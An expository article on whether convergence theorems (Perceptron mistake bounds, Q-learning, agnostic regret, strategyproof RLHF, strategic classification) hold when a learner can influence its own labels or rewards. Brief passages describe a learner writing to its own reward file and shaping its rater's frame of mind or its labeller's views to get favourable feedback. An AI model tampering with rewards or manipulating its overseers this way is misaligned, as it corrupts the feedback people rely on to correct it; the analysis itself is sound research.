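# Convergence guarantees for learning from training feedback that the learner can influence

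## What do mistake bounds and convergence theorems promise, and what do they assume?

A convergence guarantee is a theorem that, given enough feedback, a learning algorithm will stop making errors or its estimates will approach a fixed value. Feedback means the labels, rewards or approval scores on which the algorithm trains. The earliest guarantees date from around 1960 and cover programs that sort examples into two classes. Later ones cover programs that learn which actions to take. The classical versions assume that the feedback comes from a labelling rule or reward function that stays the same whatever the learner does.

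In practice, a learner often has some effect on its own feedback. Spammers reword their messages once a filter begins to block them, and a recommendation system trains on the clicks of people whose tastes it has helped to form. To judge whether the classical theorems still apply, we need to know whether learning still settles, whether it settles on the intended target (the labelling rule or reward function that the designers want learned), and which assumption determines each answer. The oldest proofs are a good place to start because they are short enough to show line by line where they assume a fixed source of feedback.

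### The online setting

Much of the theory concerns examples that arrive one at a time. In *Learning Quickly When Irrelevant Attributes Abound*, Littlestone (1988) divided learning into trials. In each trial of this online protocol, the learner receives an example, predicts its label, finds out whether the prediction was right, and may then update its rule. A mistake bound is an upper limit on the number of wrong predictions the learner can make, however long the sequence runs. The online protocol does not require independent examples from one unchanging distribution. Kanade motivates the framework in *Mistake-Bounded Learning*, a set of Oxford lecture notes, by pointing out that such examples are not always available.

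Linear rules are the simplest to study. Each example is a list of numbers x, called its features, with a label y that is either +1 or −1. A linear classifier has a list of weights w. It multiplies each feature by its weight, adds up the results to get w·x, and predicts the sign of the total. The points where w·x = 0 form the boundary between the two classes. Data are separable when a single linear rule classifies every example correctly, and the margin γ is the distance from that rule's boundary to the nearest example. If the separating weights w* are scaled so that y(w*·x) is at least 1 for every example and exactly 1 for the nearest, the margin is γ = 1/|w*|, where |w*| is the length of the vector.

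Often no rule fits perfectly, and a raw count of mistakes is then a poor measure of the learner's quality. The usual substitute is regret, which is the learner's total loss minus the total loss of the best fixed rule on the same sequence. Foster's *Adaptive Online Learning* defines it this way, with both totals taken over the outcomes that actually occurred. If a learner makes 130 mistakes on data where the best fixed rule makes 100, its regret is 30. Where a perfect rule exists, the best fixed rule makes no mistakes, so regret equals the mistake count. Cesa-Bianchi and Orabona note in their survey that the evaluation covers the whole series of models the learner passes through, each judged on the next item, rather than one finished model.

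### The Perceptron and its proof

Frank Rosenblatt designed the Perceptron in 1958, and Kanade credits Block and Novikoff with the first proofs, a few years later, that it converges. The algorithm starts with all its weights w at zero and changes them only when it misclassifies an example. If the example is x and its correct label is y, the algorithm replaces w with w + yx, which adds x to the weights when the label is positive and subtracts it when the label is negative.

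If the data are separable with margin γ and no example is longer than R, the Perceptron makes at most R²/γ² mistakes. Lecture notes from MIT give a proof that uses only two quantities, the overlap w·w* and the squared length |w|².

Each mistake on an example (x, y) increases the overlap w·w* by y(w*·x), which is at least 1 because of how w* is scaled. The overlap starts at zero, so it is at least M after M mistakes.

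The same mistake also changes the squared length of the weight vector, |w|², by 2y(w·x) + |x|². The first term is zero or negative because the learner got this example wrong, and the second is at most R². After M mistakes, |w|² is therefore at most MR².

The overlap of two vectors cannot exceed the product of their lengths. Putting the pieces together gives

M ≤ w·w* ≤ |w| |w*| ≤ √M · R · |w*|,

and dividing by √M and squaring leaves M ≤ R²|w*|², which is R²/γ².

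For example, suppose R = 1 and γ = 0.1, so that |w*| = 10 and the bound is 100 mistakes. After M mistakes, the length of w must be at least M/10 and at most √M. This range is 2.5 to 5 after 25 mistakes, and it shrinks to the single value 10 after 100. A 101st mistake is impossible because the length of w would have to be at least 10.1 and at most about 10.05.

The number of features does not appear in this argument, as *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine-learning textbook, points out. A filter that tracks a million words has the same mistake bound as one that tracks ten, provided R and γ are the same. The margin matters much more, since halving it quadruples the bound.

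### What the proof uses

In the proof, the bound on length requires that the learner made a mistake and that the example was no longer than R, and both facts hold no matter who supplied the example or why. The growth of the overlap requires that w* fit the example just received, with the label just received. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* and the plain-language version in Oregon State University's *Perceptron Convergence Theorem and Proof* (2023) both mark the corresponding line of their proofs as the one that uses separability.

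No line requires the examples to be independent, or typical, or chosen in advance. Someone could watch the weights after every round and pick the next example to do the most damage, and the ceiling would still be R²/γ². Littlestone makes the same point about mistake bounds in general: "the selection and ordering can be done by an adversary." What the proof does need is that one w*, the same in every round, fit every labelled example as the learner received it. (Strictly, w* has to fit only the examples on which the learner errs, since the others leave the weights alone.)

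So influence over the data does not by itself break the bound. Littlestone's paper gives a stronger example, in which the labels also depend on what the learner predicts. It uses the halving algorithm, which works for any finite set H of candidate rules. The learner keeps a list of the rules that agree with every label so far and predicts by majority vote among them. When a prediction is wrong, the learner removes the rules that voted for it, which make up at least half the list. The correct rule is never removed, so the learner can make at most log₂|H| mistakes, which is 10 for 1,024 candidates.

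The theorem's limit on mistakes holds even if an opponent chooses the labels, provided that some rule in H fits all of them in the end. In one of Kanade's examples, each candidate rule is a cut-off on the whole numbers from 1 to 1,024, and a number gets the label 1 if it is at or above the cut-off. The opponent shows the number 512, which splits the candidates evenly, waits for the prediction, and declares it wrong. That leaves 512 candidates. The opponent does the same in each of the next nine rounds, always showing a number that splits the remaining candidates evenly. Every label depends on the learner's own prediction. After ten rounds, the learner has made exactly the ten mistakes that the theorem allows, and only one cut-off fits all the labels. To stay consistent, the opponent must label every later number by that cut-off, so the learner can predict the rest correctly.

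The example also shows why the Perceptron's theorem includes a margin. If cut-offs can lie anywhere on a continuous line, the opponent can always pick another point between the surviving cut-offs and force another mistake, while some rule still fits every label given so far. Kanade notes that no online algorithm can have a finite mistake bound for threshold rules without a margin condition. In the terms of the Perceptron proof, the opponent keeps the data separable at every stage while the margin γ shrinks towards zero, so the bound R²/γ² grows without limit. The theorem therefore needs a common separator with a margin fixed for the whole sequence.

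Contradictory labels on a single example are enough to rule out a common separator. If the Perceptron sees x = (1, 0) in every round, always with the label opposite to its prediction, its weights alternate between (0, 0) and (−1, 0), and it makes a mistake every time. No w* fits both labels, so nothing forces the overlap to grow, and the argument that limited the mistakes to 100 no longer applies. Altered features can also make the data inseparable. Ahmadi, Beyhaghi and colleagues (2020) note in *The Strategic Perceptron* that when people adjust their features to get a better classification, the classifier may receive inseparable data even though their true features are separable.

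A little inconsistency does less harm than this might suggest. *Perceptron Mistake Bounds* (Mohri and Rostamizadeh, 2013) surveys bounds that hold for any sequence of labels. They compare the Perceptron with an arbitrary linear rule, using the rule's hinge loss on each example at a chosen margin γ. The loss is zero when the example lies on the correct side at a distance of at least γ, and it rises linearly as the example falls short of that, reaching 2 at distance γ on the wrong side. If Λ is the rule's total loss over the rounds in which the Perceptron errs, the Perceptron makes at most (R/γ + √Λ)² mistakes. With R = 1 and γ = 0.1, the bound is 100 mistakes when Λ = 0, as in the separable case, 225 when Λ = 25, and 900 when Λ = 400.

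These figures are still bounds, but they are no longer constant. *Multiclass Linear Perceptrons with Multiplicative Margins* (2026) draws the same distinction for classifiers with more than two classes, where the bounds for non-separable data grow with the number of training examples. If a labeller makes a dozen errors and then no more, the learner makes a limited number of extra mistakes. If contradictions continue at a steady rate, the bound grows with the length of the sequence and the learner may never converge.

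### What a bound leaves open

A mistake bound limits how many errors a learner makes, but not when it makes them. Littlestone explains that an adversary could repeat one familiar example as often as it liked before introducing examples the learner cannot yet handle. A learner that has made 40 mistakes under a bound of 100 might have finished learning, or it might still make 60 more.

Kanade shows how to turn a mistake bound into a test of whether the learner's current rule is accurate, assuming the examples come independently from one fixed distribution. Suppose a learner makes at most 100 mistakes in total and stops the first time it gets 760 examples in a row right. A rule that errs on 1 per cent or more of examples has less than one chance in 2,000 of getting through 760 in a row without a mistake. The learner goes through at most 100 rules before its final one, so the chance that it stops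 on a rule that bad is at most 5 per cent.

Unlike the mistake bound, the test depends on independence. Suppose a spam filter wrongly blocks one kind of honest message, and the senders stop writing. The filter may then go thousands of messages without an error because the messages it would get wrong no longer arrive. The bound of R²/γ² still holds, but a clean record is no longer good evidence that the rule is accurate. Losing that evidence may matter more than losing the bound would to anyone deciding whether to rely on the filter.

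The final rule also doesn't have to be w*. Separable data have infinitely many separators, and according to Oregon State University's page, the Perceptron finds one of them, "but not necessarily the same oracle vector that you have in your mind". Two separators that agree on every message received so far can disagree on the next one.

A more serious problem for designers is that the theorem counts only disagreements with the feedback as mistakes. The proof never refers to the intended target, and w* is any rule that fits the labels as given. Suppose someone reverses every label in a separable data set. The reversed labels are separable by −w* with the same margin. With R = 1 and γ = 0.1, the Perceptron will make at most 100 mistakes by the reversed labels and will then agree with them on every further example, so it will be wrong by the intended rule every time. A less crude case is a reviewer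 who marks any message containing a link as spam. If a linear rule with a margin describes that habit, the theorem guarantees that the filter will learn it within a fixed number of corrections.

Smooth convergence is therefore poor evidence that the labels are correct. If a labeller consistently follows a false rule, the theorem still applies and training converges cleanly. It does not apply when an honest labeller occasionally clicks the wrong button, because those errors leave the data with no common separator and the learner keeps making mistakes.

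### The same assumption in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning concerns programs that act, and its standard model is the Markov decision process. *An Elementary Proof that Q-learning Converges Almost Surely* (Regehr and Ayoub, 2021) defines this process by a set of states, a set of actions, a law giving the probability of each next state, a reward function that gives the number (the reward) the learner receives for each action in each state, and a discount rate that makes later rewards count for less. The aim is to find a policy, or rule for choosing actions, with the highest expected total of discounted reward.

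Q-learning is a method for finding an optimal policy without knowing the transition law or the reward function in advance. The learner keeps a table with one entry for each pair of state and action. Each entry estimates the total discounted reward that will follow if the learner takes that action in that state and acts as well as possible afterwards. After each step, the learner moves the entry for the state and action it just used part of the way towards the reward it received plus the discounted value of the highest entry for the new state. The step size is the fraction of the way it moves.

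Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, proved that with probability 1 the table converges to the true optimal values. Their theorem has four conditions besides the table itself:

- Rewards stay within some fixed limit.
- The learner tries every action in every state infinitely often.
- The step sizes for each pair add up to infinity while their squares add up to a finite number, so that learning never stops too early and noise still averages out.
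- The mean reward "depends only on the state and action".

*Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states the theorem in essentially the same terms, with a fixed reward function built into the definition of the optimal values.

As with the Perceptron, much of what the learner can influence does not threaten convergence. Its choices determine which states it visits, and the theorem permits that. *A Discrete-Time Switching System Analysis of Q-learning* (2021) notes that the visits can follow any pattern as long as every state-action pair keeps being visited. But the theorem also assumes that each pair's mean reward is fixed. Watkins and Dayan's proof treats each past step as a card in a deck and analyzes an artificial process that replays those cards. As the deck grows, the average reward on a pair's cards approaches that pair's true mean, and the estimates converge too. If the mean changes, the cards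 mix rewards with different means, and their average may not converge.

A small example shows the failure when every other condition holds. There is one state and one action, future rewards are ignored, and the step sizes make the estimate a plain average of the rewards so far. A human rater scores the action 0 once, then 1 twice, then 0 four times, then 1 eight times, and keeps alternating in blocks that double in length. The rewards stay between 0 and 1, and the learner tries the action for ever. The average is two-thirds after each block of ones and close to one-third after each long block of zeros, so it never converges.

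An obvious repair is to include the rater's frame of mind in the state. The mean reward may then depend only on state and action again, and the theorem applies if the learner can keep returning to every such state. An irreversible change of mind would violate that condition. But the optimal values now include whatever the learner gains by putting the rater in a generous frame of mind. Converging to those values means finding the best policy for the recorded reward, so the gap between feedback and intended target that appeared with the reversed labels remains.

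### Where influence can enter

A learner can influence its feedback at four points, and each affects the assumptions differently. A spam filter that trains on its users' corrections can influence its feedback at all four.

The learner can affect which examples arrive. When a spam filter blocks one kind of message, spammers try another, and honest senders whose mail keeps getting blocked stop writing. The mistake bound still holds as long as a single separator classifies all the examples correctly with the assumed margin. Q-learning's convergence guarantee also holds, unless the learner permanently stops visiting a state or trying an action. But people can infer less from a good record when the learner has influenced which examples it received.

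The learner can affect the features of its training examples. For example, a sender can rewrite a message, without changing its purpose, so that the filter's current weights w give it a passing score. The label still reflects what the message is, but the features have changed in response to w, so a separator for the original messages may not separate the rewritten ones.

A learner can affect the label or reward recorded for an example without changing the example. If a user never opens the spam folder and the system treats silence as agreement, it records the filter's errors there as correct. A program that can write to the file where its rewards are stored can record its errors as correct directly. Whether learning converges then depends on whether the recorded feedback follows one fixed rule, and even if it does, that rule may well be wrong.

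Finally, the learner can change the person or program that gives the feedback. If the filter hides every newsletter for a year, a user may come to sincerely regard newsletters as spam and label them that way. If a second program supplies the labels, it may have trained on the filter's earlier decisions. In both cases, every label is correct by the labeller's own standard, and a check that compares the records with the labeller's current opinion would find no errors. While the labeller is changing, old and new labels may contradict each other, which may leave no common separator. Once the change is complete, the labels can be consistent again, and the theorem will apply from then on to the labeller's new rule.

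## What happens when labels are chosen by an adversary or by a labeller with a stake in the result?

The Perceptron's mistake bound holds even if an opponent picks both the examples and the labels, as long as a single linear rule fits every label with a margin. Real labellers may not meet that condition, and two extreme cases show what can happen when they don't.

When the label is always the opposite of the prediction, which we can call self-defeating, a deterministic learner (one that makes no random choices) errs in every round. Labels can also be self-confirming, meaning they always copy the prediction. This happens when a spam filter treats silence as agreement and the user never looks at its decisions. The learner then makes no recorded mistakes, so a Perceptron keeps its starting weights. This record satisfies every mistake bound but provides no information about the intended target.

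A learner can still reach its target when some of the labels only confirm its own decisions. Suppose the user checks each decision with a probability of one in ten, corrects it if it is wrong, and otherwise lets it stand. The Perceptron's weights then change only when the user corrects a decision. If a linear rule with R/γ = 10 fits the intended labels, there can be at most 100 corrections. Each wrong decision has a one in ten chance of being corrected, so the expected number of wrong decisions is at most 1,000, and learning is up to ten times slower than if the user checked every decision.

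This calculation holds only if the checks are random. A user who reads only the inbox will never correct the filter for hiding a legitimate message, so the feedback doesn't limit how many such errors the filter makes.

### How many false labels can the Perceptron tolerate?

Suppose a rule w* with margin γ fits the intended labels, but some of the labels the learner receives are false. We can adapt the Perceptron proof to measure their effect. Let M be the number of rounds in which the prediction differs from the label received, and let k be the number of those rounds in which the label was false.

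A mistake on a true label still raises the overlap w·w* by at least 1. A mistake on a false label pushes the weights the wrong way and can lower the overlap by as much as R|w*|, which is R/γ. After M mistakes, the overlap is therefore at least (M − k) − kR/γ. The other half of the proof, which limits the length of w, works for any labels, so the overlap is still at most (R/γ)√M. Together these give

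M − k(1 + R/γ) ≤ (R/γ)√M.

With R/γ = 10, the limit is 100 mistakes when k = 0, 121 when k = 1, and 194 when k = 5. If false labels are a fixed share of the mistakes, the limit is 493 at 5 per cent and 6,944 at 8 per cent. Once the share reaches 1/(1 + R/γ), about 9 per cent here, the left-hand side is zero or negative, so the inequality holds for every M and the argument gives no bound.

The learner can fail at that point. Suppose every message in a sequence is legitimate, so its true label is −1. Two borderline messages have the features (−0.1, 0.995) and (−0.1, −0.995), and a clear-cut one has (−1, 0). The weights (10, 0) classify all three correctly with a margin of 0.1. After two corrections on the borderline messages, the Perceptron's weights are (0.2, 0), which also classify all three correctly. Now an opponent labels the clear-cut message as spam. The weights change to (−0.8, 0),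 which misclassify all three. Showing the two borderline messages alternately with honest labels brings the weights back to (0.2, 0) after ten more mistakes. The opponent can repeat this cycle forever, and each false label undoes ten honest corrections.

The 9 per cent is a share of the mistakes, and it can correspond to a much smaller share of the messages. As a filter improves, it agrees with nearly all the true labels, so false labels make up a growing share of its remaining mistakes. A user who keeps mislabelling one message in a thousand will eventually push that share to the threshold.

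The formula also leaves out false labels that agree with the prediction. Each of these hides a real error that neither k nor M includes, so the formula doesn't limit how many such errors occur. With only two classes, a false label that contradicts the prediction means that the prediction was right, so at most 189 of the 194 possible mistakes when k = 5 are real errors.

*Large Margin Classification Using the Perceptron Algorithm* (Freund and Schapire, 1999) gives a different bound for data that no linear rule fits. Given any linear rule, an example's shortfall is how far it falls short of being on the correct side at distance γ. If D is the square root of the sum of the squared shortfalls, the Perceptron makes at most ((R + D)/γ)² mistakes. The proof gives each example its own extra feature to make up its shortfall. The enlarged data are separable, so the original theorem applies. The extra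 features don't alter any prediction, because each is non-zero for only one example.

With R = 1 and γ = 0.1, the worst false label has a shortfall of 1.1, or a hinge loss of 11 in units of the margin. This loss can also be used in Mohri and Rostamizadeh's bound (R/γ + √Λ)². The table compares the limits on mistakes when every false label is as damaging as possible.

| False labels (k) | Direct calculation | Mohri and Rostamizadeh | Freund and Schapire |
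|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 121 | 177 | 441 |
| 5 | 194 | 303 | 1,196 |
| 20 | 426 | 616 | 3,503 |

The direct calculation is a special case of another inequality in Mohri and Rostamizadeh's survey, so its lower figures are not new. Freund and Schapire's bounds are higher here because their method squares each loss, which turns a loss of 11 into 121. Squaring shrinks losses below 1, so their bound can be better when many examples fall slightly short of the margin. Both published bounds hold for comparison with any linear rule, including one that fits the false labels. If a labeller's lies follow a pattern, the lowest bound may come from the labeller's rule rather than the designers'.

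### Regret when no rule fits the labels

When false labels are common, theorists usually bound regret instead of mistakes. *Agnostic Online Learning* (Ben-David, Pál and Shalev-Shwartz, 2009) extended Littlestone's theory to sequences that no candidate rule fits. "Agnostic" means the theory makes no assumption about how the labels arise.

Even low regret can't be guaranteed without some restriction on the labeller. Ben-David and colleagues cite Thomas Cover's 1965 observation to this effect. Suppose there are only two candidate rules, one that calls every message spam and one that calls none spam. If the label is always the opposite of the prediction, a deterministic learner makes 10,000 mistakes in 10,000 rounds. The two rules disagree about every message, so one of them makes at most 5,000 mistakes. The learner's regret is therefore at least half the number of rounds, however long it trains.

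The standard solution is to have the learner predict at random, with probabilities that depend on past data, and to require the labeller to fix the label before the random draw. Both parts are needed. If the learner is deterministic, a labeller who knows the algorithm can work out the prediction in advance and commit to the opposite label. If the learner randomises but the labeller sees the prediction before choosing the label, the labeller can still contradict it every time. With both parts, the labeller knows at most the probabilities. If the learner is equally likely to predict either of two labels, whichever one the labeller picks has a one-half chance of matching the prediction.

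For a finite list of N rules, the learner can use a version of the weighted majority algorithm. Each rule starts with a weight of 1. In each round, the learner predicts "spam" with probability equal to the share of the total weight held by rules that vote for it. When the label arrives, the learner multiplies the weight of every rule that was wrong by a fixed factor less than 1. With a suitable factor, the expected regret after T rounds is at most √(½ T ln N).

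For Cover's two rules and 10,000 rounds, this bound is about 59 mistakes, compared with the 5,000 or more that a deterministic learner can make. For 1,024 rules, it is about 186 over 10,000 rounds and 1,862 over a million rounds, or less than 0.2 per cent of them. Ben-David and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can guarantee regret that grows more slowly than √T.

The labeller may still react to earlier predictions, since the authors note that their results adapt to that case. A reviewer who marks today's messages harshly because of yesterday's errors doesn't break the guarantee. One who sees the filter's verdict before giving a label can. This is a practical reason to collect the label first and show the prediction afterwards. (A separate measure, policy regret, allows for the different labels that other predictions would have drawn.)

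For linear rules, the agnostic theory removes the 9 per cent threshold. A false label, however blatant, counts as only one mistake for the comparison rule, whereas it could add 11 to the hinge loss. Suppose R = 1, γ = 0.1 and 10 per cent of the labels in a million rounds are false. If w* fits all the true labels with that margin, it disagrees with 100,000 of the labels received, and the learner's expected number of mistakes is at most about 126,300. But the algorithm behind this guarantee would have to run more than 10⁴⁰⁰ simulated predictors in parallel, while the Perceptron needs only one list of weights.

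A more basic limitation is that regret, like the mistake bound, is measured against the labels the learner receives, whether or not they are true. In the million-round example, the learner could agree with all 100,000 false labels and still meet the guarantee.

The same paper does contain a guarantee about the true labels, but it requires the labelling errors to be random. Suppose one of the N rules is correct and each label is wrong independently with probability at most q, where q is below one half. The expected number of predictions that are wrong by the true rule is then at most

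ln N / (1 − 2√(q(1 − q))).

With 1,024 rules and a quarter of the labels wrong, this comes to about 52 errors, however long the sequence runs. After 10,000 rounds, the labeller will have made around 2,500 errors. A learner can therefore become far more accurate than its labeller when the labeller's errors are random, but this guarantee does not hold when someone chooses which labels to falsify.

### Labellers who want a particular result

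Labellers more often want a system to favour their own tastes, politics or products than to make as many mistakes as possible. Mechanism design, a branch of economics, studies how to combine people's reports when they may misreport to get their way. A procedure is strategyproof if nobody can get a result they like better by misreporting, whatever the others report.

Suppose three reviewers set the strictness of a filter on a scale from 0 to 100, and each wants the setting to be as close as possible to their own ideal, which is 30, 40 and 80 respectively. If the system takes the mean, honest reports give 50. The third reviewer can report 100 and move the result to about 57. If reports had no upper limit, the third reviewer could report 170 and bring the result to 80.

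If the system takes the median, honest reports give 40. If the third reviewer reports 100, the result stays at 40, and if they report below 40, it moves further from 80. The first reviewer also can only leave the result unchanged or move it further from their ideal, and the second already has their ideal setting, so nobody can gain by lying. The median achieves this by ignoring how far the outer reports are from the middle, which an honest group might want the system to take into account.

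The problem matters for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way to train language models. People compare pairs of outputs, and the developer fits a reward function to their choices and trains the model to score well on it. If the labellers disagree for reasons that the reward function leaves out, the fitting implicitly combines their choices by the Borda count, a voting rule that gives each option a point for every rival a voter ranks below it. A voter can therefore help a favourite by ranking its strongest rival last. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), a survey, reports that this can give labellers a reason to misreport.

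*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two labellers. The first labeller cares only about an output's first feature, and the second labeller cares only about its second. Output a has feature values (½, ½) and output b has (¾, 0). If both labellers are honest, a system that maximises the total reward chooses a, which is worth ½ to each of them. But the first labeller can pretend to dislike the second feature as much as the second labeller likes it. The two reports about that feature then cancel, so the system chooses b. The first labeller now gets ¾, the second gets nothing, and the total falls from 1 to ¾.

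One labeller can do much more harm than that. In another of their constructions, nine labellers mildly want helpful answers and a tenth wants answers to mention a certain product. The system must choose between two answers. One is very helpful, and the other is useless but offers a little of what the tenth labeller wants and is written in verse, which none of the labellers care about. The tenth labeller falsely claims to care strongly about verse, so the system picks the useless answer. The group loses nearly all the value it could have had, and the tenth labeller gains only slightly.

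The example relies on the honest labellers having weak preferences. The system limits how strong a preference anyone can report, and the nine honest preferences together only just equal that limit. A single labeller would have far less power over a group that felt strongly. The example shows that no general guarantee is possible for this method, but we can't infer from it how much harm to expect from a typical labeller.

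### What does strategyproofness cost?

A developer could insist on a strategyproof method, but Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, with n labellers, any such method may in the worst case achieve as little as 1/n of the best possible welfare, however much data it has. Welfare here means the average of the labellers' true rewards.

The proof turns the learning problem into an election. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a deterministic strategyproof voting rule with at least three possible outcomes always gives the same voter their first choice. Suppose ten labellers each have a different favourite, worth 1 to that labeller and almost nothing to the others, and all share a second choice worth nearly 1 to each of them. The shared choice has a total value of almost 10, while a rule that follows one labeller gets about 1. The result also extends to methods that use chance.

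They avoid this limit by assuming that the system can adjust each feature of its behaviour independently. The system then doesn't have to give up one feature to get another, as it did in the choice between a and b. It can give each labeller the feature they want, so the first labeller gains nothing by pretending to dislike the feature the second wants.

Labellers may still disagree about a single feature, so the method takes the median of their reported weights for it. Suppose two labellers want longer answers, with a weight of +1 each, and a third wants shorter ones, with a weight of −1. The sum favours longer answers, but the third labeller can reverse it by reporting −3. The median is +1 either way. If the method had everyone's exact reported weights, it would be fully strategyproof. In practice it estimates them from a limited number of comparisons, and errors in the estimates can let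 a labeller gain by lying. The bound on that gain halves when each labeller supplies four times as many comparisons, provided the comparisons cover every way the system might end up behaving.

The paper also concludes that the method approaches the best average welfare as the numbers of labellers and comparisons grow. This conclusion relies on the median of many labellers' weights approaching the mean, which is reasonable for a symmetric population but fails for a skewed one. If two-thirds of people give answer length a weight of +1 and one-third give it −3, the median is +1 and the mean is −⅓, no matter how many people take part. The method would then favour longer answers, although shorter ones would give a higher average reward.

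The result also assumes that rewards are a weighted sum of known features, and that labellers choose between outputs by a standard random model in which the better output wins more often as its advantage grows. A dishonest labeller is assumed to follow one false set of weights throughout. Strategyproofness removes only the motive to lie, so someone who sincerely prefers flattering answers to accurate ones can report that preference honestly, and the method will count it in full.

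Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, set aside how to estimate preferences and asked which ways of combining them are strategyproof. One strategyproof method is to hold a separate vote on each question the system will face. Each vote records only which option a person prefers, not how strongly, so exaggerating achieves nothing. Another is to pick a person at random and follow that person's choice, which economists call random dictatorship.

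Random dictatorship can do very badly when a few people have a great deal at stake. If 99 people slightly prefer one option and one person would suffer severely from it, the method will choose it 99 times in 100. The paper proves that the worst-case loss from any random dictatorship, relative to the best achievable welfare, has no upper limit. In tests on real preferences about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and language-model answers, the method lost only a limited share of the best achievable welfare, because the data did not contain this pattern of a few people with far more at stake than the rest. This is some evidence that the worst cases are unusual, though four data sets can't show how people would behave if they knew that lying might benefit them.

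In a 2026 paper, Wojtowicz and colleagues find that ordinary RLHF, which pools everyone's labels, becomes strategyproof if labellers always choose the option they prefer, which seems at first to contradict Kleine Buening and colleagues. Random variation in people's choices conveys how strongly they feel. A person with a slight preference for one answer might choose it 60 per cent of the time, and could gain influence by choosing it every time. Someone who already chooses it every time cannot exaggerate further. The two papers also study different systems. Wojtowicz and colleagues consider a model that samples its answers from the fitted probabilities, and they assume that training and deployment involve the same mix of questions. The manipulable methods in Kleine Buening and colleagues' 2025 paper always choose the behaviour with the highest fitted reward.

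Payments can also discourage lying. A Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) scheme charges each participant for the loss their report causes others. In the example with outputs a and b, the lie raises the first labeller's reward by ¼ but lowers the second labeller's by ½. The first labeller would have to pay that ½, so honesty is the better choice. Kleine Buening and colleagues object that payments are often impractical. The scheme also needs a common scale for money and preferences.

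*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes peer prediction, a different kind of payment scheme for cases where nobody can check whether an answer is right. It pays labellers according to how their answers relate to those of other labellers. If a simple version pays two labellers whenever their answers match, and both can see the model's output, they can copy the model's suggestion and collect every payment. The labels then become self-confirming again.

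## What happens when people change their data to suit the current classifier?

Someone who opens extra credit cards to raise a credit score changes the lender's data without becoming more likely to repay. The label, whether the person repays, is still correct, but the features are partly a response to the lender's own rule. Strategic classification is the study of how to learn a classifier when people spend money or effort to change their features and get a better result.

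*The Strategic Perceptron*, by Ahmadi and colleagues, studies a simple version of the problem. Each person has true features z and a true label, +1 if the learner should accept them and −1 if it should reject them. Some linear rule w* classifies everyone correctly by their true features with margin γ, and no z is longer than R. In each round, the learner publishes its weights w, and a person arrives who has seen them. Acceptance adds 1 to that person's payoff and each unit of distance moved subtracts 1/α, so nobody moves further than α. Anyone who can gain acceptance within that distance takes the shortest route, which is in the direction of w. Everyone else stays put. The learner sees only the features x that the person presents, makes its decision, and then finds out the true label.

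Moving affects appearances only. If applicants responded by paying off their debts, their labels might change too, and the theorems below would not apply.

### How the Perceptron ends up in a cycle

In one example, three people start at A = (−1, 0), B = (0, −1) and C = (−0.5, −1). Only B deserves acceptance, and each person can move up to 0.5. The ordinary Perceptron accepts anyone for whom w·x is zero or more. A arrives once, and then B and C alternate.

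| Weights | Person | Features shown | Decision | True label | New weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | A | (−1, 0) | accept | −1 | (1, 0) |
| (1, 0) | B | (0, −1) | accept | +1 | (1, 0) |
| (1, 0) | C | (0, −1) | accept | −1 | (1, 1) |
| (1, 1) | B | (0, −1) | reject | +1 | (1, 0) |

In the third round, C moves by 0.5 to exactly B's position. The correction on C tilts the boundary so far that B, now 0.71 away, cannot reach it. The correction on B then undoes the correction on C, and every decision from the third round onwards is wrong.

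The true features are separable by w* = (4, −1), with a margin of about 0.24. If nobody changed their features, the Perceptron would make at most 21 mistakes. The original proof fails because it relies on the overlap w·w* growing with each correction, which happens only when w* fits the example as the learner received it. Here w* fits C's true features but not the ones C showed, so the correction on C lowers the overlap from 4 to 3. The correction on B raises it back to 4, and this cycle repeats forever. The half of the proof that limits the length of w still holds.

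The rule w = (1, 0.5) works for all three people. B is 0.45 from the boundary and can cross it, while A and C are both 0.89 away and cannot. The separator w* would not work if the learner published it with a cut-off of zero, because C is only 0.24 from that boundary and would cross it.

Ahmadi and colleagues show that the Perceptron can still cycle when it has a movable threshold, which learners usually get by adding a feature that equals 1 for everyone. Such a threshold would let the learner move the boundary of w* back by α, and w* fails only because people can step over that boundary. In their second example, everyone lies on one line, with A at −1, C at 0.5 and B at 1. Again only B deserves acceptance, and α is 0.5. Any cut-off above 1 and no higher than 1.5 would be perfect. After a mistake on A, the learner accepts anyone at 1 or above, so it accepts B but also C, who moves to 1. Correcting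 that mistake produces a rule that rejects everyone, including B. Correcting the mistake on B restores the cut-off at 1, and the cycle repeats. As in the first example, the learner receives the same point with both labels, so its corrections cancel.

### The repair

The repaired algorithm makes two changes. Call (w·x)/|w| a person's score, which is their distance from the line w·x = 0, counted as negative on the far side. The algorithm accepts only people whose score is at least α. (While w is still zero it accepts everyone, so nobody has a reason to move before the first mistake.)

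With this threshold, anyone whose true score is between 0 and α moves up to exactly α and is accepted. Anyone with a true score below 0 doesn't move, because α is too far away to be worth reaching. The decisions are therefore the same as if the learner had applied a threshold of zero to the true features, and nobody shows a score strictly between 0 and α.

The learner still cannot tell where a person who shows a score of exactly α started. Under the second change, if such a person turns out to have a negative label, the learner moves their data point back by the full α, to a score of 0, before updating its weights. This new point, called a surrogate, may be further back than the person's true position, but an error in that direction is safe. The learner leaves positive examples where they are.

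The mistake bound follows from the same two quantities as in the original proof. Here x̃ is the point used in the update. We assume that w·w* is not negative, which is true after the first mistake because the person involved had not moved.

- A positive example may have moved in the direction of w. Since w·w* ≥ 0, moving that way can only increase w*·x, so w*·x̃ is still at least 1.
- A negative surrogate lies at the true position or behind it, measured along w. By the same reasoning, w*·x̃ is at most −1.

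Every correction therefore raises the overlap by at least 1, which also keeps it from becoming negative later.

Each correction adds at most |x̃|² to |w|², because y(w·x̃) ≤ 0 whenever the algorithm makes a mistake. A positive person whom it rejects has a score of 0 or less, since nobody shows a score in the gap. A negative person whom it accepts either has a score above α or is replaced by a surrogate with a score of 0. No x̃ is longer than R + α, so the rest of the original proof holds with R + α in place of R, and the algorithm makes at most (R + α)²/γ² mistakes. With R = 1, γ = 0.1 and α = 0.5, the limit is 225 mistakes, compared with 100 when nobody can move.

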